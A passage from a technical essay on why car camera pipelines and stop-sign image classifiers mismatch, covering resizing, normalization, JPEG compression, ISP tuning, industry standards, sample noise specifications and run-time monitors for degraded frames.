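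The number of resizing steps can also change a classifier's answer. A camera may shrink a frame before the classifier's software shrinks it again, and halving an image twice usually gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. Shocher (2026) shrank 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels in one to five steps in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*. With common libraries, the number of steps changed some of the classifier's answers. The experiment measured consistency, so it doesn't show which number of steps gives the best accuracy.

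Resizing can also distort a picture's proportions, and engineers may mistake the result for a camera problem. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), researchers tested a hospital-trained model on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. When the software squeezed each image into the network's input shape, the model measured every head as too small, with an average error of 49.5 mm. Padding the images to keep their proportions reduced the error to 16.6 mm, so squeezing had roughly tripled the apparent gap between the devices. A nearly sevenfold gap remained even with the best software, so resizing does not explain the device problem. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that padding can also change the accuracy of vision-language models, which are sensitive to resampling too.

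### Scaling the numbers

The software then converts the pixel values to the range the network received in training. The usual recipe divides by 255, subtracts the average for the ImageNet pictures and divides by their standard deviation. For red, the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229, so the stop-sign pixel's red value becomes

(200/255 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 1.31

If the software skips the division by 255, the result is

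(200 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 871

With the correct preprocessing, no red value can exceed 2.25. A network that receives a red value of 871 will produce nonsense, and the team will probably notice on the first trial.

Other scaling errors are less obvious. Some networks are trained on pixel values from −1 to 1. If they receive values from 0 to 1, black becomes mid-grey while white stays white, so the picture looks washed out. Qiu and colleagues point out that recognition still seems to work, but they measured accuracy losses of up to 20 percent. A team might easily blame such losses on the camera or the weather.

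A different resizing method lowered the accuracy of the same networks by only 1 to 3 percent. Nobody is likely to investigate a loss that small, especially if road pictures are harder to classify than test pictures anyway. But *SysNoise* (2023), a study of differences between training and deployment software, found that several small losses can add up. The researchers trained more than 20 networks with one fixed set of software and then changed parts of that software. They also stored the networks' numbers with 8 bits instead of 32, which is common on small computers. The table gives the accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers with matching software and the points they lost after each change.

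| Network | Accuracy with matching software | Decoder | Resizing, average (worst) | Colour format | 8-bit numbers | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 (9.3) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 (1.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| ViT-Base | 84.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 (0.7) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost the most. For ResNet-50, the last column also includes a change in how one layer rounds the size of its output. The losses don't simply add up, since ResNet-50 lost 0.06 of a point from switching to 8-bit numbers alone but 1.09 points when the switch came on top of the other changes.

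Detectors were more sensitive. One based on ResNet-50 started with a mean average precision of 37.4 and lost 10.7 points when the researchers combined all the changes. Tested alone, a mismatch in whether to add 1 when calculating box edges lowered precision by 2.4 points.

### Compression and published robustness scores

Cameras and data teams compress pictures to save space. As with the vision-language models, average accuracy can hide the effect. Cidon and colleagues saved the same phone photographs as JPEG files at three quality levels. For 7.6 percent of the photographs, the network was right at one quality level and wrong at another, but its overall accuracy barely changed: 54.0 percent at the highest quality, 54.3 at the middle and 54.5 at the lowest.

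Compression can do far more damage to pictures that are already noisy. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network, trained with Gaussian noise, on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It classified 57 percent of the pictures correctly when the noise was added in memory and the pictures went straight to the network, but only 10 percent when it was given the benchmark's published JPEG files, which had the same type and strength of noise. In one example, the network classified a picture as "space shuttle" with 99 percent confidence before compression and as "submarine" afterwards, though a person can hardly see the difference.

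The averages over all five noise strengths show how much this affects the apparent benefit of noise training.

| Inception v3 | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| Trained with noise | 67.5 | 40.3 |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 27.2 points on images held in memory but by only 3.7 points on images saved as JPEG files. This is probably because the training noise was independent from pixel to pixel, whereas JPEG errors extend across whole blocks of pixels.

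A published ImageNet-C score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used. Two methods can look very different because one team added the corruption in memory and the other downloaded the compressed files. Ford and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish between the two versions, and note that the benchmark's original results came from the compressed files. The difference also matters in practice to a carmaker, because a repair that works on noise added in memory may do little for a camera that compresses its frames.

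The difference also affects the earlier estimate, based on Ford and colleagues' in-memory scores, that mismatch causes most of the accuracy loss in noise. The same calculation on the compressed files would attribute 35.6 points to lost information and only 3.7 to mismatch. This split would be misleading because the noise-trained network is itself mismatched with compressed noise.

An uncompressed camera feed may also be a mismatch for a classifier trained on JPEG files, even though it contains more information. Parmar and colleagues found a similar effect in a score that compares generated pictures with real ones using features from an Inception network. When the real pictures had been JPEG-compressed, compressing the generated ones too could improve the score.

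### Comparing the two processing paths

A simple test can expose most of these faults before a car goes on the road. Engineers save raw frames from the car's camera, run identical copies through the training software and the car's software, and compare the results after each conversion. They don't need to label the pictures, because the test only checks whether the two sets of results match.

Qiu and colleagues built a tool for this kind of comparison. It records the output of each step in both paths and divides the typical difference between them by the range of the values. A sudden jump in this ratio points to the step that caused it. If the two arrays already differ when they reach the network, the fault is in the conversions, and the tool can test likely causes, for example by reversing the colour order in one array and checking whether the two then match. Developers need to add fewer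 than 15 lines of code, and recording takes at most 3 milliseconds per frame. The tool also found faults inside TensorFlow's software for phones that had reduced the accuracy of some 8-bit networks to zero.

The test frames should include strong colours, which reveal a wrong channel order, fine stripes, which reveal aliasing, and noisy scenes from dusk, which reveal differences in filtering and compression that a clean daytime picture might not. Harmless decoder differences can change a pixel by one level, so engineers should also count how many of the classifier's answers change. Comparing only the average accuracy of the two paths would miss changes that cancel out, as they did in the JPEG experiment.

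Sharing code between training and use avoids many of these differences. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that does this by routing every picture through the same conversion function. A car can't always do the same, because its hardware may not support the training library. The comparison test then depends on a correct reference path. Qiu and colleagues warn that app developers often have to write that path themselves and may repeat in it the mistake they are looking for. If the reference is correct and the two paths agree, but the classifier still fails at dusk, the engineers can look for the cause in the camera's pictures or in the classifier's training.

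## Why camera builders and classifier builders assume different things

A car can misread stop signs at dusk even if its software converts every picture correctly and both its camera and its classifier meet their targets. The camera team's targets mostly concern how pictures look to people. The classifier team's main target is a score on a stored set of pictures. Unless someone adds another target, nobody has to check how well the classifier reads pictures from this camera.

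### Two measures of success

In *VisionISP*, Wu, Isikdogan and colleagues (2019) explain that engineers usually tune an ISP for human viewers. They warn that this tuning may not help a computer vision system and can even make it less accurate. For example, strong noise reduction may make a picture look better but remove detail that a network could have used.

The usual measures of an ISP's quality reflect the same aim. Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019), in *ISP4ML*, list three: how closely the picture matches a clean reference, how much contrast fine detail keeps, and how highly people rate the result. They add that in many driver-assistance systems, people look at the pictures only to debug the software.

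Hansen and colleagues also tested whether noise reduction helps a classifier. They turned ImageNet pictures into simulated raw data and trained small networks called MobileNets on them, with and without a denoising step. Denoising raised accuracy by an average of 0.27 points on raw pictures and 0.09 points on fully processed ones, which is within the normal variation between training runs. So denoising, which matters a great deal to photographers, can make almost no difference to the accuracy of a network that has learned to handle noise. The experiment does not show whether a classifier trained on clean pictures can do without denoising, because each network was tested on the kind of picture it had trained on.

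The classifier team has a different blind spot. It typically chooses the model with the best score on a fixed test set, which can be the wrong model. Take the hypothetical classifier from earlier, with an error rate of 2 percent on clean pictures and 40 percent on noisy ones. Suppose a rival errs on 2.5 percent of clean pictures and 6 percent of noisy ones. If 1 percent of the test pictures are noisy, the first model has an overall error rate of 2.4 percent against the rival's 2.5, so a team that follows the usual procedure correctly would pick the first. But if half the pictures taken at dusk are noisy, the first model errs on 21 percent of them and the rival on only 4.3 percent.

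### The ISP as an informal standard

If ISPs serve human taste, a carmaker might consider removing the ISP and giving the classifier raw images. Hansen and colleagues found a good reason for caution. They trained a MobileNet on simulated pictures from one sensor, an ON Semiconductor AR0231, and tested it on simulated pictures from another, a Sony IMX290. With an ISP tuned for each sensor, the change of sensor cost 4.3 points of accuracy. Without an ISP, it cost 21.8 points. (The accuracies they list for raw images, 53.9 and 31.7 percent, imply a loss of 22.2, but the difference is too small to matter.)

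Raw values depend on the sensor's colour filters, its gain and the value it gives to black. An ISP corrects for these, so the same scene looks similar whichever sensor recorded it. Most training pictures have also been through an ISP made for human viewers, and a car camera with such an ISP produces similar pictures. Wu and colleagues, who want to retune ISPs for machines, agree that it can be useful for an ISP to even out the differences between cameras. The network can then use its capacity for recognising objects.

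This protection probably does not extend to severe noise. Hansen and colleagues also took 4,000 real raw photographs of 50 objects in varied light and ran them through networks trained on the simulated pictures. Networks given images processed by the full ISP beat those given raw images at three of the four network sizes, but even the best network got only 15 percent of the photographs right. The researchers blame difficult lighting and much higher noise than in ImageNet. An ISP can bring colour and brightness close to a shared convention, but it can't make up for light the sensor never collected. The convention is also unwritten, so a camera supplier has no obvious reason to tell the classifier team about a software update that makes its pictures smoother or sharper.

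### Information that never reaches the other team

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied failures of this kind across the software industry. Three groups usually handle a machine learning system: data scientists build the model, software engineers fit it into a larger product, and operations staff run and monitor it. The researchers call a problem a mismatch if it occurred because someone in one group made a wrong assumption about part of the system, and shared information would have prevented it.

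Between November 2019 and July 2020, researchers interviewed 20 practitioners for an hour each and asked for examples of mismatches. Two researchers independently judged whether each example met the definition, and a third helped settle disagreements. They identified 140 mismatches and 232 instances of information that nobody had passed on, since one mismatch could involve several missing pieces of information.

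The largest group, 36 percent of the instances, concerned the trained model itself. Software engineers often received no specification or test cases for it. Any test data they did receive tended to leave out faulty inputs and inputs unlike the training data, the kinds a noisy camera would produce. Another 16 percent concerned the environment in which the model runs, and 15 percent concerned its purpose.

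About a quarter of the instances involved data, and these fell into three categories. The table shows the most common gap in each. The researchers state the first count, and the other two follow from their percentages.

| Missing information | Category and its share of all instances | Share of the category | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| How, when and where the raw data was collected | Raw data, 10 percent | 48 percent | 11 |
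| Statistics on the data the model receives in use | Operational data, 8 percent | 37 percent | 7 |
| How the training data was prepared from raw data | Training data, 6 percent | 62 percent | 8 |

All three gaps could occur with the stop-sign classifier. Its builders may not know which cameras took the training pictures, how noisy the car's pictures are at dusk, or whether someone removed blurry and grainy pictures from the collection. The percentages in the third column are shares of small categories, though, and the three gaps together make up only about 26 of the 232 instances, or 11 percent, so undocumented data was a regular cause of trouble but not the main one.

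One operations worker described a case similar to the stop sign example. The prototype's data had gone through a long, complicated series of processing steps, but the deployed system took data straight from the sensor. Engineers then had to rebuild the processing on board, and there were many ways to get it wrong.

Lewis and colleagues ran a survey to check their categories and received 31 responses. Fifteen of the 16 data scientists, all 10 software engineers and 4 of the 5 other respondents rated statistics on operational data as important or very important. But nearly every item scored about as well, so the survey is little help in deciding which information to share first.

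The evidence has other limits. The researchers knew all the interviewees from earlier work, and 15 of the 31 survey responces came from those same interviewees. Most participants were data scientists, and when the researchers asked for help finding operations staff, most interviewees could not name anyone in that role on their team. This gap may explain why measurements from running systems received more "not important" ratings than any other item about the operating environment, even though missing measurements caused 20 of the reported problems. The researchers' definition also excluded every problem that shared information would not have solved, so their study can't show what fraction of all failures better documentation would prevent.

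### Clean training data and dirty lenses

A second interview study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), covers the gap between training data and working sensors more directly. It draws on interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. All worked on applications with serious consequences, such as cancer detection and road safety, and 21 worked mainly on computer vision. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which an early data problem causes a growing series of later problems, and found at least one in 92 percent of the practitioners' accounts.

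The most common kind, which 54.7 percent had experienced, came from contact with the physical world. Teams had trained their models on tidy data, often from controlled settings, and then connected them to sensors that got dirty, moved or aged. In one case, models trained to detect eye disease on noise-free pictures failed when specks of dust appeared on the images. A team working on road safety in India found that a slight movement of a camera could stop its system from detecting traffic violations. Another practitioner warned that a model could wrongly classify an out-of-focus picture, or one with a drop of oil on it, as cancer.

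These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always did so after the system was in use. A carmaker could sell many cars before one appeared.

Practitioners gave reasons why capable people let this happen. Better models lead to publications and jobs, while careful data work is hard to measure and rarely earns credit. An engineer who spends a month photographing signs at dusk may have less to show for it than one who raises the test score by half a point. University courses use small, clean datasets and teach little about collecting data. Clients expect high accuracy quickly and seldom want to pay for better data.

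The figures come from what participants remembered and chose to report, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks and personal contacts. The 92 percent is a share of the people interviewed, not a failure rate for AI projects. The study is better evidence of how these failures develop than of how often they occur.

### Why testing doesn't reveal the mismatch

When a team splits one collection at random, the same cameras supply both the training and the test pictures, so the test score is unaffected by any difference between those cameras and the car's. Warden, Stewart and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Sensors*, point out that teams rarely collect all their training data with the hardware of the final product. Often someone else collected it and left no record of the properties that matter in use, such as field of view, shutter time, white balance, demosaicing,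 automatic exposure and resolution.

A JPEG or PNG file records the picture's width and height and how the pixel values are stored, but not how noisy the picture is. It may also record the exposure time and ISO setting, but these aren't enough to work out the noise in the finished picture, which also depends on the sensor, the light and the ISP. Resizing changes the noise again and may leave the recorded settings untouched. Some raw files do contain a noise profile, but Bhatt and Kaiser found with iPhones that the profile can be badly wrong.

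Software engineers rely on such descriptions to catch incompatible parts. For example, a program designed to take a number will usually reject a word. But a classifier designed to take 150,528 pixel values accepts any picture with that many, even if it is grainy or pure static, because noise changes the values and not the format.

A road test can miss the problem too. Suppose a team drives past 500 signs, 10 of them at dusk, with a classifier that errs on 2 percent of clean pictures and 40 percent of noisy ones. The team should expect about 14 errors, 10 in good light and 4 at dusk. Without the dusk weakness, it would expect 10, give or take 3, so 14 would not look alarming. The team would notice the pattern only if it counted the dusk signs separately.

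Warden and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy with the final hardware and software, on pictures that represent real use. If accuracy is too low, the team can retrain the model or adjust the camera. They note that this costs money on every project, because product teams often choose a sensor for its price or availability, and they have to repeat the tests for each new sensor.

### Writing the assumptions down

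Some of these failures would be easy to prevent if each team had the other's numbers. Lewis and colleagues proposed descriptors for this purpose: short files, in a format that programs can read, that list the properties of the data, the model and the system around it. Each known mismatch becomes a rule that software can check. For the stop sign, a rule might be

highest noise from the camera ≤ highest noise in the classifier's tests

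A program could compare the two values before anyone installs the camera. Lewis and colleagues also sketched a tool for systems already in use, which would compare the distribution of incoming data with a stored description of the training data. In 2021 the descriptors were still a plan, so the study contains no evidence that they prevent failures.

Warden and colleagues proposed a datasheet for sensors with a built-in model. It would combine the usual electrical data with facts about the model, its training data and its accuracy under different conditions. Stewart, Warden and colleagues developed the template in *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023) and filled it in for two person detectors. They tested their own detector on 38 volunteers at three light levels and at distances of 1, 3 and 5 metres. Light made little difference, but accuracy dropped sharply between 3 and 5 metres.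 A buyer could not have learned this from the camera's specification or the model's test score alone.

The same example shows how a datasheet can mislead. The dimmest of the three light levels was 208 lux, about 100 times as bright as late dusk. Stewart and colleagues suspect that light mattered little because people stood out clearly against the test room. A reader who saw only "little effect of lighting" might install the sensor on a dark street. Commercial secrecy is also an obstacle, because the company that made the second detector needed to hide details of its training data and model. The researchers also noted that no standard or certification body existed specifically for such sensors.

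A datasheet reports how accuracy varies under the conditions someone chose to test. Oala and colleagues developed a way to search for the harmful conditions. They wrote the steps of an ISP as formulas with adjustable settings and connected them to a trained network. An algorithm then changed the settings to maximize the network's errors while keeping the pictures close to the originals. The model's developer could give customers the resulting list of settings that the network tolerates and settings to avoid.

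For a network that classifies blood cells, the riskiest ISP settings were the black level (the value subtracted so that black comes out as zero) and the denoising strength. A sign classifier might have different weak points, but its developers could find them the same way if they had raw images and knew the ISP's steps. The method covers only the ISP, so it can't find a weakness to a new lens or a noisier sensor.

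### What the standards cover

Standards bodies have dealt with the camera and the vehicle's safety separately. The main camera standard in industrial imaging is EMVA 1288, from the European Machine Vision Association, which describes it as a way to measure cameras and sensors so that buyers can compare them or calculate how a system will perform. The measurements include quantum efficiency, gain and the noise in darkness. Release 4.0, from June 2021, appears to be the latest version. It added a second, more general method because, as Jaehne explains in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, more and more cameras process their images internally and no longer fit the simple linear model.

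A buyer can calculate an infrared camera's noise in darkness from a datasheet published by the camera maker Baumer (2024). The datasheet gives a variance in darkness of 29.88 squared digital levels and a gain of 0.023 levels per electron, so the noise is √29.88 / 0.023, or about 240 electrons. Infrared sensors of this type are much noisier than the sensors in ordinary car cameras. The 240-electron figure applies to an exposure of 12.5 milliseconds, a gain setting of 1.0 and a room at 21.5 °C. It would not hold for the same camera in a hot car, so a useful specification has to include the conditions along with the number.

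Carmakers have had their own image quality standard since March 2025, when the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2020-2024, *Standard for Automotive System Image Quality*, almost nine years after approving the project (IEEE, 2025). In an earlier white paper, the same working group had complained that the industry had no consistent way to measure the image quality of car cameras, either for human viewers or for computer vision. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *P2020*, the standard sets out test methods that carmakers and their suppliers can use to compare cameras. The standard is active, and IEEE has authorised a new project under the same title, whose scope includes noise, flare, flicker, dynamic range and resolution.

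With these documents, a supplier can state a camera's noise in terms a carmaker understands. But the carmaker can't tell from the documents whether the noise is acceptable, because that depends on the classifier and how it was trained.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the problem at the level of the vehicle. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm performs poorly in certain conditions. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, assess the risk and test how the vehicle behaves. A noisy stop sign at dusk fits this description, since the camera and the classifier both work as designed. But the standard's process can help only if the developers think of dusk noise as a trigger or find it in testing.

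ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. It covers the risk from inadequate outputs as well as design errors and hardware faults. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The summary of a late draft included the quality and completeness of data among its subjects. The document does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so a numerical noise limit for a sign classifier would not belong there.

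ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It is still in print, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. Two preliminary projects to revise it have the status "abandon", so the form of its successor is uncertain.

A carmaker could therefore measure its camera using the IEEE methods and organise its safety work according to the two ISO documents, and still not know how much noise its classifier can tolerate. The two teams have to work out that limit themselves.

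### A sample specification

The table below sketches an agreement between the supplier of the stop-sign camera and the team that built the classifier. The values are illustrative. Noise is given as the standard deviation, σ, at mid-grey, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the finished frame before any cropping or resizing.

| Property | Range from the camera | Range in the classifier's tests | Action outside the tested range |
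|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.005 in daylight to 0.22 late in the dusk | Up to 0.05 | Treat the sign as unread and slow down gently |
| Exposure time | 0.1 to 30 milliseconds | Up to 10 milliseconds at 54 km/h | Shorten the exposure, then check the noise again |
| Width of the sign | 30 pixels at 50 metres, more when closer | 30 pixels or more | Wait for a closer frame |
| Processing | ISP version 4.2, JPEG quality 95 | The same version and quality | Repeat the joint test before releasing the update |

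The teams can see the mismatch in the first row without driving the car. The camera's noise can reach 0.22, more than four times the highest level in the classifier's tests. The teams can then look for a better camera or a more robust classifier, or decide that the car must not rely on the classifier at dusk.

A planner may find a light level easier to work with than σ. In the sample camera, a σ of 0.05 corresponds to about 100 electrons per pixel, which takes about 167 photons if the sensor converts 60 percent of them. Collecting that many photons requires at least 36 lux with pixels 3 micrometres wide, an f/1.8 lens and an exposure of 10 milliseconds. Late dusk provides only about 2 lux, so the car would leave the tested range well before then unless its headlights lit the sign brightly enough.

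The rows also depend on each other. An exposure of 30 milliseconds would lower the threshold from 36 lux to 12, but it would smear a nearby sign by about 7 pixels and break the limit in the second row. If no setting satisfies both limits, the car has to treat the sign as unread.

That response also has to be safe. Sudden braking whenever a picture is noisy could cause a rear-end collision, and a driver who gets a warning at every sign will soon ignore the warnings. The car also needs a run-time monitor to detect when a picture is outside the limits.

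The limits are hard to rely on without a record of how the teams tested them. For each noise level, the specification should give the number of signs, the share the classifier got right and the source of the pictures. The number of signs matters because small tests prove little. If the classifier reads 100 independent signs at σ = 0.05 without an error, the team can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate at that noise level is below 3 percent, since a classifier with a 3 percent error rate would pass this test only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hundred frames of the same sign would be much weaker evidence.

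The source matters because a team that tests with artificial damage can choose the wrong model. Oala and colleagues compared two ways of testing their blood-cell classifiers. When they changed the ISP's steps, average accuracy fell from 82 to 80 percent. When they added standard corruptions to finished pictures, it fell to 55 percent. The two tests differed in severity, so the gap alone doesn't show that either is wrong. But no classifier ranked in the top three on both. A team that tests with pictures from the actual camera doesn't have to guess which test is more realistic.

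### Can such a list ever be complete?

A sceptic could object that four rows, or even forty, will never fully describe a picture. Two pictures with the same σ can affect a classifier differently if one has independent noise and the other has blotches left by an ISP. The size of a change to the picture doesn't reliably predict the loss of accuracy either. In Oala and colleagues' search, changes to the blur settings altered the pictures almost twice as much as changes to the black level, but the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. Eight properties with five levels each give 390,625 combinations, far more than anyone will photograph. The next failure may also come from something nobody listed, such as a flickering LED lamp or a new coating on the windscreen. A signed specification could then do harm by making both teams feel safe.

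Warden and colleagues concede that their proposed test for person detectors ignores lighting, but argue that even imperfect tests would help builders compare components and plan for realistic performance. The sample specification supports their argument, since a single row was enough to show that the camera and the classifier were mismatched.

A specification can control properties it doesn't list. The last row fixes the camera's software version, and a similar row could fix the sensor and lens models. As long as these stay the same, so do most of the properties that nobody thought to measure, including how the ISP smooths noise. A joint test on real frames from that camera then also covers any unlisted properties that appear in those frames. When a supplier changes a part, the teams repeat the test, even if every listed number is unchanged.

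No document can remove the danger from conditions that are missing from both the list and the test frames, so the objection is right that a specification cannot prove safety. It is a much weaker argument against writing one, because a supplier can measure its camera's noise at dusk, and a classifier team that never receives the figure has to discover it on the road.

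## Detecting images that are too degraded to trust

A written limit on noise protects a car only if the car can detect when an image exceeds it. A run-time monitor runs beside the classifier and flags images whose labels the car shouldn't rely on. The monitor doesn't have the correct label on the road, so it has to use the image, the network's inner layers or the classifier's output.

### What a monitor can measure

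The most direct kind of monitor estimates noise from the pixels. One simple method subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. In a smooth area the scene nearly cancels, leaving noise with a standard deviation of √2 σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. Edges also produce large differences, but most pictures contain few of them, so the monitor takes the median absolute difference. For Gaussian noise this median is 0.95σ.

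Smoothing by an ISP can make this monitor underestimate noise. If smoothing has left neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.5, the monitor reports only 71 percent of the true noise, so an image with true noise of σ = 0.06 would pass a limit of 0.05. Gravel and leaves cause the opposite error, because their fine texture looks like noise. Measuring the raw image avoids the error from smoothing but not the one from texture.

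Blur monitors look for a lack of sharp changes. A common one adds up each pixel's four neighbours, subtracts four times the pixel itself and computes the variance of the results over the picture. This variance is lower for blurred pictures than for sharp ones. But independent pixel noise with variance σ² adds 20σ² to it, so a picture that is both noisy and blurred, like those produced by long exposures at dusk, can pass as sharp.

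Another approach compares whole distributions of values. Khademi, Hopka and Upadhyay (2023), in *Model Monitoring and Robustness of In-Use Machine Learning Models*, tested the population stability index (PSI) for this purpose at Ford. The monitor sorts pixel values into bins and compares the share in each bin:

PSI = Σ (s_i − t_i) · ln(s_i / t_i)

Here s_i and t_i are the shares of the original and new values in bin i. The index is zero when the shares match and has no upper limit. Suppose 70 percent of a clean sign's pixels are dark, 5 percent mid-toned and 25 percent bright, and noise changes the shares to 60, 20 and 20 percent. The index is then 0.015 + 0.208 + 0.011, or 0.23. Most of it comes from the mid-tones, whose share quadrupled.

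Khademi and colleagues added noise to 10,954 daytime and 11,527 night-time video frames of traffic lights in San Diego, then compared each frame with its noisy copy. The index responded clearly to Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise by day and night. It responded moderately to speckle noise by day and less at night, probably because speckle is proportional to brightness and so barely changes dark pixels.

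In a separate test on single frames, the index mostly rose with the strength of the noise, and Gaussian noise pushed it above 1 even at the low end of the tested range. But even the smallest nonzero variance was not low for a camera. It was 0.1, a σ of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the pixel with ten electrons. So the experiment doesn't show whether the index would detect moderate noise at dusk.

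A car also has no clean copy of each frame, so it would have to compare the frame with the training pictures in general, and a night scene differs from those even without noise. Khademi and colleagues point out that the index depends on the number of bins, that nobody has established a reliable threshold for noise, and that the index does not measure where in the picture a change occurs. Shuffling all the pixels in a picture of a stop sign would turn it into static but leave the index at zero.

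Counting frames instead of pixels would avoid some of these problems. Suppose σ was above 0.05 in 1 percent of the frames used to test the classifier, but is above 0.05 in half the camera's frames at dusk. With two bins split at 0.05, the index is 2.25. This is a clear warning that the camera's frames don't match the test frames, but it doesn't identify which frames the car should reject.

Other monitors check values inside the network. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) describes one that records the highest and lowest value of each feature during training and raises an alarm when a new image produces a value outside that range. Such a monitor can detect damage that engineers didn't anticipate, but it may still miss noise. In the earlier example, noisy paint gave an edge filter an average output of 0.14, far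 below the 3.2 from a real edge, so the filter's output would stay well within the recorded range even though the noise changes what later layers receive.

Averages over many pictures reveal this kind of change better. In the ImageNet experiments described earlier, the distance between a network's statistics on clean images and on corrupted ones tracked its error rate, so a car could compute the same distance over its last few seconds of video. However, this delays detection, and the average is hard to interpret when a batch mixes good and bad frames.

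### Why the classifier's confidence is not enough

The monitor that needs the least computation uses a number the classifier already produces, its highest softmax probability. The car might reject any label with a confidence below 90 percent. This works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right.

Noise can make a classifier more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right one. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. If "stop" leads by 3 on a clean picture, the classifier is 95 percent confident. If false edges then add 8 to the score for "yield", "yield" leads by 5 and the classifier is more than 99 percent confident in the wrong answer. The monitor would therefore rate the noisy picture as more trustworthy than the clean one.

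In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of estimating confidence on clean and increasingly corrupted images, and on other kinds of data. Calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration under shift.

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number before softmax, and engineers choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out pictures. It worked well on data like the training data but poorly under strong shift, as expected, since the number was fitted to clean pictures. Ensembles, which average the answers of several separately trained networks, worked best under strong shift, but they need several times the computation. Khademi and colleagues also warn that two networks can agree on a wrong answer.

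Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the most recent image models of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated and lost less calibration than older models when images differed from the training data. The 2019 results may therefore be too pessimistic for a current model. A carmaker still has to measure calibration on noisy pictures from its own camera, since a model can be well calibrated on average over many kinds of corruption but poorly calibrated on that camera's noise.

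### Catching bad pictures and catching wrong answers

Ferreira and colleagues compared three monitors, which used the network's inputs, inner layers and outputs, respectively. The 79 test datasets covered noise, severe sensor failures, other distribution shifts, unfamiliar classes and adversarial examples. The researchers concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

A monitor can aim to detect unfamiliar pictures or to prevent wrong answers. Ferreira and colleagues scored monitors on both, because flagging a noisy picture does no good if the classifier would have read it correctly.

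The hypothetical classifier errs on 2 percent of clean frames and 40 percent of noisy ones, so without a monitor it gets 790 of 1,000 frames right and 210 wrong if half of them are noisy. A perfect noise detector rejects all 500 noisy frames, which prevents 200 wrong answers but also discards 300 right ones. If a decision counts as correct when the monitor either rejects a wrong answer or accepts a right one, the share of correct decisions falls from 79 to 69 percent. However, only 10 wrong answers reach the rest of the car, down from 210. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

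The benchmark tested three monitors, all general ones derived from training data. A monitor that measures noise directly might do better on noisy pictures. The benchmark also presented its images in random order, so the monitors couldn't use successive frames. Even so, the results are a good reason not to install a monitor based on its design alone.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is unusable, and a monitor flags 95 percent of unusable frames and 1 percent of good ones. Of 100,000 frames, 100 are unusable, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good frames. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged frames, or about 9 percent, are unusable.

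At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames take about 56 minutes, so the driver would get a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. This happens even when the monitor is working properly, because good frames are so common that a small error rate on them produces many alarms. The same monitor is far more useful where bad frames are common.

| Share of frames that are unusable | Correct alarms per 100,000 frames | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
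|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

A team that tests its monitor on equal numbers of good and bad images will get the results in the last row. Its customers will get results closer to those in the first row, because they mostly drive in good light.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more unusable frames. If its readings follow bell curves of equal width for good and unusable frames, cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent lowers the share of unusable frames it catches from 95 to 81 percent. About 45 percent of the alarms would then be for unusable frames.

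Using several frames seems to be a better trade-off. Fog and dusk last for many frames, so the car could wait until the monitor has flagged three in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent from frame to frame, it would flag three good frames in a row once in a million times (0.01³) and three unusable ones 86 percent of the time (0.95³). With 1 group in 1,000 unusable, 99.9 percent of the alarms would be right. Requiring only two flags out of three would catch 99 percent of the unusable groups, but 77 percent of the alarms would be right. Three frames take about a tenth of a second, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 1.5 metres.

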